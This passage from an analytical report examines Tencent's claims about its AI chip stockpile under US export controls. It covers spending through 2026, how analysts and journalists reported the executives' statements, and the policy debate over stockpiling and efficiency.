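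In November 2026, Lau came close to confirming that Tencent depends partly on foreign sites. He told analysts that the supply of advanced computing power available to Chinese companies abroad, whether rented or built, had shrunk and that training would suffer. Yicai Global reported that this might delay Tencent's next model. Lau was speaking about the whole Chinese industry, but a shortage abroad would hardly delay Hunyuan if Tencent had all the training chips it needed at home.

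### 2026: more spending and a possible delay

Tencent's spending passed its late-2024 peak in the second quarter of 2026. On the 12 August call, Mitchell said the new money would go first to training larger and better Hunyuan models over the coming months and second to inference for WorkBuddy, according to Huang (2026), in *同比大增176%！腾讯二季度资本开支近528亿元加速AI算力布局*. In May 2025 Lau had put advertising and recommendation ahead of training. He was allocating chips Tencent already had, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable, but Hunyuan had clearly moved up in priority.

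Lau called the AI spending a one-off, concentrated in 2026 and 2027. He said Tencent could rent out the infrastructure if its AI products failed, and could already resell orders placed a few months earlier at a profit of more than 30%. Tencent executives also expected to have ample GPUs and ASICs by the end of the year and in 2027, which implies that they did not have ample supplies in August. The larger supply would let them offer more to cloud customers.

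Quarterly capital expenditure had reached 39% of revenue by the 18 November call. Mitchell said cash payments would stay near their peak through 2027 and then probably fall. Operating profit, excluding items such as share-based pay, had dropped 6% from a year earlier. It would have risen 8% without the AI products, according to Yicai's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

All this is hard to reconcile with Tencent's claim in November 2025 that it had enough chips for internal use. Much of the difference is demand that came later. WorkBuddy's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than five times its second-quarter revenue, and each paying user needs inference. Supply had also changed. Mitchell said Chinese chips were now producing far more tokens than Tencent had imagined a year earlier and ran Hy4 flash efficiently. He saw no harm so far to the cloud business from the limits on advanced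 chips.

Lau argued in May 2025 that Hunyuan could keep improving without an ever-larger cluster, but that reasoning has held up less well. By August 2026 larger models were the first priority for new spending, and Hy4 preview had more than twice as many parameters as Hy3. Lau's stated aim was now to reach the state of the art, which required more chips than continuing to release new versions. The earlier claim to have enough chips was true mainly because it covered only those continued releases.

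He has since made a similar argument about the new equipment. He said in November that once Tencent finishes building, it can keep training new generations of models on the same infrastructure from 2028, because computing efficiency doubles every year. That works only if each year's models need no more than twice the computation of the previous year's. The requirement grew faster than that in the six months between Hunyuan-Large and TurboS.

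The expectation of ample chips and the warning of a delay, made three months apart, can both be right. Tencent may have plenty of chips for inference, many of them Chinese, and still lack the advanced ones it wants for training. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Lau expects Chinese suppliers to catch up eventually, though he accepted that the US embargo would slow AI in the meantime.

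## How analysts, journalists and policy researchers read the claims

Outsiders had no way to check Lau's claims, so their reactions show how they understood him and can't settle whether he was right.

### Financial analysts: from US limits to Tencent's caution

Kenneth Fong of UBS asked Lau in November 2023, and again in May 2025, whether US restrictions would hurt Tencent's AI plans. By August 2025 analysts were asking about low spending instead. Robin Zhu of Bernstein asked that month why the company wasn't putting far more capital into AI, and in November an analyst asked whether it was investing so cautiously that competitors would take market share. Lau's answers may have encouraged this shift, because low spending looks like a choice once a company says it has enough chips.

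Tencent's November results showed that advertising revenue had grown 21% despite limits on its GPU purchases. *Tencent Earnings*, from the investment research firm Morningstar, took this as a reason to worry less that US chip restrictions would derail the company's AI plans. Morningstar kept its estimate of the shares' fair value at HK$800. But Lau had said in May that advertising would get chips before anything else, so growth in advertising doesn't rule out a shortage for Hunyuan.

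Another, less flattering explanation for why Tencent had enough chips is that it needed fewer because it wasn't trying to lead. In December 2025, Osawa, Liu and Yang wrote in *Tencent Poaches ByteDance Researchers as China AI Race Heats Up* that Tencent had seemed to be mostly "sitting on the sidelines" while other Chinese companies competed to build the best models. They also reported that Tencent had begun hiring researchers from ByteDance, which suggests that it was becoming more ambitious.

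A year later, Zhu opened the questions on the November 2026 call by returning to Fong's original concern and asking about the new US rule on remote computing. Lau replied that the next Hunyuan would take longer. The technology commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) wrote in *小微日活3000万* that the market had expected Hy5 around the turn of the year, given how often Tencent had been releasing major versions. According to the same account, Mitchell said the recent changes were leading Tencent to withdraw from some prepaid computing contracts. That makes it more likely that at least some of the prepayments were for chips outside China.

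Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, was more pessimistic about the whole industry. In *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026), Sun argues that Chinese chips can handle some inference but that training the most advanced models requires the most advanced processors. The gap with US companies could widen over the next two years as they install newer Nvidia chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, disagrees about training. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Wu told analysts the chips from Alibaba's own T-Head division could already fully support training even for "ultra-large-scale" models. Wu had a reason to praise the chips, because Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and a strong model trained on them would be better evidence than his statement.

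### What the headlines left out

Reporters who heard the same answer in November 2023 gave readers different impressions of it. Bloomberg (2023) opened with Tencent dismissing concerns that US controls would constrain its AI development, "at least for the foreseeable future", and put Lau's admission about the cloud business at the end. *Tencent says has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but seeking to buy domestic* (Ye, 2023), published by Reuters, mentioned the stockpile and the harm to cloud services in its first sentence and the search for Chinese chips in its second. CNN's *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements*, by Toh, gave the stockpile and the search equal weight in its headline but mentioned the cloud business only late in the article. It described the problem as reselling "components", but Tencent rents out time on chips that it keeps.

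The headlines omitted the cloud admission. The headline of Deng's article said that Tencent "can shoulder" the restrictions, which fairly summarizes Lau's view of Hunyuan but not of the cloud. Zuhair wrote in *Tencent Stockpiled Enough NVIDIA AI GPUs* that Chinese companies had enough GPUs "to last them for generations". Lau meant versions of Hunyuan, but readers of a hardware news site could easily take "generations" to mean generations of GPUs, which are much further apart.

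Other Chinese companies had described their reserves in more useful terms. Kai-Fu Lee said his start-up 01.AI had enough chips for 18 months, and the video company Kuaishou had 10,000 A800s (a slower relative of the H800), according to a Morningstar analyst cited by Bloomberg. Lau gave neither a number of chips nor a length of time, which would at least have set a date for checking his claim.

In May 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”* put "generations" in quotation marks and gave the full phrase, "for a few more generations", in its first sentence. Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs* also quoted the full phrase. Neither outlet converted it into years. The headline of Benzinga's *Tencent Says It Has Enough High-End AI Chips to Train Models* came closest, because it dropped "a few more" and left "for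 generations", which in ordinary English means decades. Benzinga also wrote that Tencent's software work was "effectively doubling GPU capacity", although Lau had only said what a doubling of efficiency would be worth.

The stockpile Lau described came largely from Nvidia, and he said Tencent was still exploring chips from Chinese suppliers. Some writers nonetheless treated the stockpile as a sign of Chinese technological independence. The graphics analyst Peddie titled an article *We don't need your stinkin' chips, says Tencent*, though Lau had said nothing to justify that. Tom's Hardware suggested that US sanctions "may have backfired" and that Chinese software and hardware now made Western AI technology unnecessary. Caixin Global's *Tencent Pushes Forward on AI Despite US Chip Curbs* (2025) stayed closer to Lau's answer by leading with his plan to use the stockpile first in businesses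 that earn money.

The August 2025 call also produced two quite different headlines. Li wrote that Tencent was "playing down" the interruption in H20 supplies. The consultancy Trivium China drew a more practical conclusion in *Tencent pauses H20 buys amid CAC scrutiny* (2025), referring to China's internet regulator. Both follow from what Lau said. Having enough chips for training made it easier for Tencent to wait for Beijing to decide.

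### The policy argument over stockpiling

Chinese companies were buying chips ahead of US restrictions before Hunyuan existed. Huawei had built up a two-year supply before the US tightened its restrictions in 2020, according to a report that Toh cites from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Researchers who favour controls and those who think they are futile mostly agree that such buying happens, but disagree about the remedy.

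In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, use Tencent as their main example of export controls failing. They argue that companies stockpile chips whenever they expect new limits, and that better software then lets them do more with the chips they can still get. Their best evidence is Hunyuan-Large. Tencent stated in the documentation released with the model that its engineers trained it on H20s, which were legal to export at the time. The training code is consistent with this but can't prove it, since the settings show only that the engineers used fairly recent Nvidia data-centre chips.

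If the documentation is right, Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on later chips, so the model is little evidence about the H800 stockpile of 2023. It would still support the argument that controls on one chip achieve little while a usable substitute remains on sale. But Gupta and colleagues underestimate how much worse the substitute is. They put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, when its computing speed is only 15% as high.

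Gupta and colleagues have weaker evidence that Tencent had restricted chips. They cite Tencent engineers who reported using A100s for an image model in 2024, but Nvidia could sell those chips freely in China until the 2022 rules. They also cite a video-game model whose researchers used eight H100s, enough to fill a single server, but the paper on that model did not mention Tencent.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, also saw Chinese companies buying ahead but wanted Washington to act faster. In 2025, IFP's *The H20 Problem* warned that Nvidia was about to export more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, to companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. That many H20s equal about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. IFP urged the government to notify Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, and the government did so that April. By then, according to Nikkei Asia,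 the three companies had already stockpiled billions of dollars' worth. Nobody has published how much of the rest arrived before the licence requirement.

Gregory Allen of CSIS traces the earlier H800 purchases to a mistake in Washington. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he writes that officials expected the October 2022 rules to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, because they assumed Nvidia would need years to design anything better within the limits. But Nvidia could slow the links on finished A100s by blowing fuses on the chip, and the H800 took only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rules weren't working, but it didn't close the gap until October 2023. In the meantime, Tencent could order H800s legally. It may have foreseen the ban, but it could have built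 up a large stock without doing so.

Allen sees what Chinese companies achieved with those chips as a delayed result of the flawed first rules, not as proof that controls can't work. His example is DeepSeek, whose V3 model ran on the same type of chip, the H800, that Lau was counting on. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the same division of opinion. Some observers thought DeepSeek had discredited the controls. Others replied that DeepSeek had used chips Chinese companies could no longer legally buy, and that the US should extend the controls to inference chips such as the H20.

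Allen has three answers to the claim that efficiency defeats controls:

- Every leading AI company was already working on efficiency, and American ones had far more chips to apply it to.
- The fair comparison is with what Chinese companies would have built with unlimited access, and by that standard they may have lost a great deal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that chip bans were his company's problem and that money never had been.
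- Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to satisfy its customers, so each one it didn't sell to China went to a buyer elsewhere, usually in the US.

These answers are strong if the controls are meant to keep American companies ahead, but they matter less if the aim is to stop Tencent from building capable models at all. In that case, Gupta and colleagues have the better argument. Neither side can use the number of Hunyuan releases to show how good the models would have been without the controls.

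The argument that controls work with a delay also needs a testable prediction. An obvious one is that companies will give training priority for chips and let shortages fall on cloud customers and inference. Tencent's behaviour in 2025 fitted this well. DeepSeek's may have too. It suffered outages and stopped accepting new users when its app became popular. Allen attributes this to a lack of computing capacity, though the company blamed cyberattacks.

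By November 2026 the pattern at Tencent had reversed, and training was suffering rather than the cloud business. The cloud mostly ran inference, and Ganglani quotes Mitchell as saying that a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could now handle it. The trouble with training partly supports Allen's 2025 prediction that controls would hurt most as developers tried to increase their computing power tenfold or more. But he had also written that the controls' success depended on keeping Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from supplying a viable alternative to Nvidia. Chinese suppliers now seem to have a viable alternative for inference on Tencent's smaller models.

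Old stockpiles can explain only part of what Chinese developers still have. EconoTimes reported a researcher's estimate that computing capacity inside China is split roughly equally among Chinese-made chips, chips that companies imported under licence or before controls, and chips that reached China in breach of the rules. The last share is especially uncertain. The estimate excludes foreign data centres, which add to the computing power available to Chinese developers. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) cites an October 2026 estimate by IFP that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. In the same article, James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, said that Chinese AI companies still depended heavily on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

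US policy on direct sales had meanwhile loosened and then stalled. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that selling H200s to China would help its AI companies make up for a shortage of training capacity in the short term. By November Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s to China.

### What the executives stood to gain

No source documents why Lau and Mitchell chose their words, so their motives can only be inferred. Sun wrote that management "tried to reassure investors" in November 2025. This is a journalist's interpretation, but a natural one. A promise of "a few more generations" sounds generous but is too vague for shareholders to easily call false later.

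It seems unlikely that Tencent was also trying to persuade Washington that its controls had failed and should be dropped. Boasting about a stockpile could just as easily have brought tighter controls, since IFP used the H20 orders to argue for them. Lau also later told analysts that a chip shortage was slowing the cloud business and that the latest rule "sets everyone back in China", which an executive trying to convince US officials that their rules were useless would be unlikely to say.

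Those admissions are more credible than the reassurances because they were bad news for shareholders, but they were also useful to Tencent. In 2024 management had blamed slow cloud growth partly on weak demand, and a shortage caused by Washington is a more comfortable explanation for the company. Saying that the rule hurts "everyone" suggests that Tencent hasn't lost ground to its Chinese competitors. Lau's prediction that they would all have to rely on Chinese chips matched what Beijing wanted.
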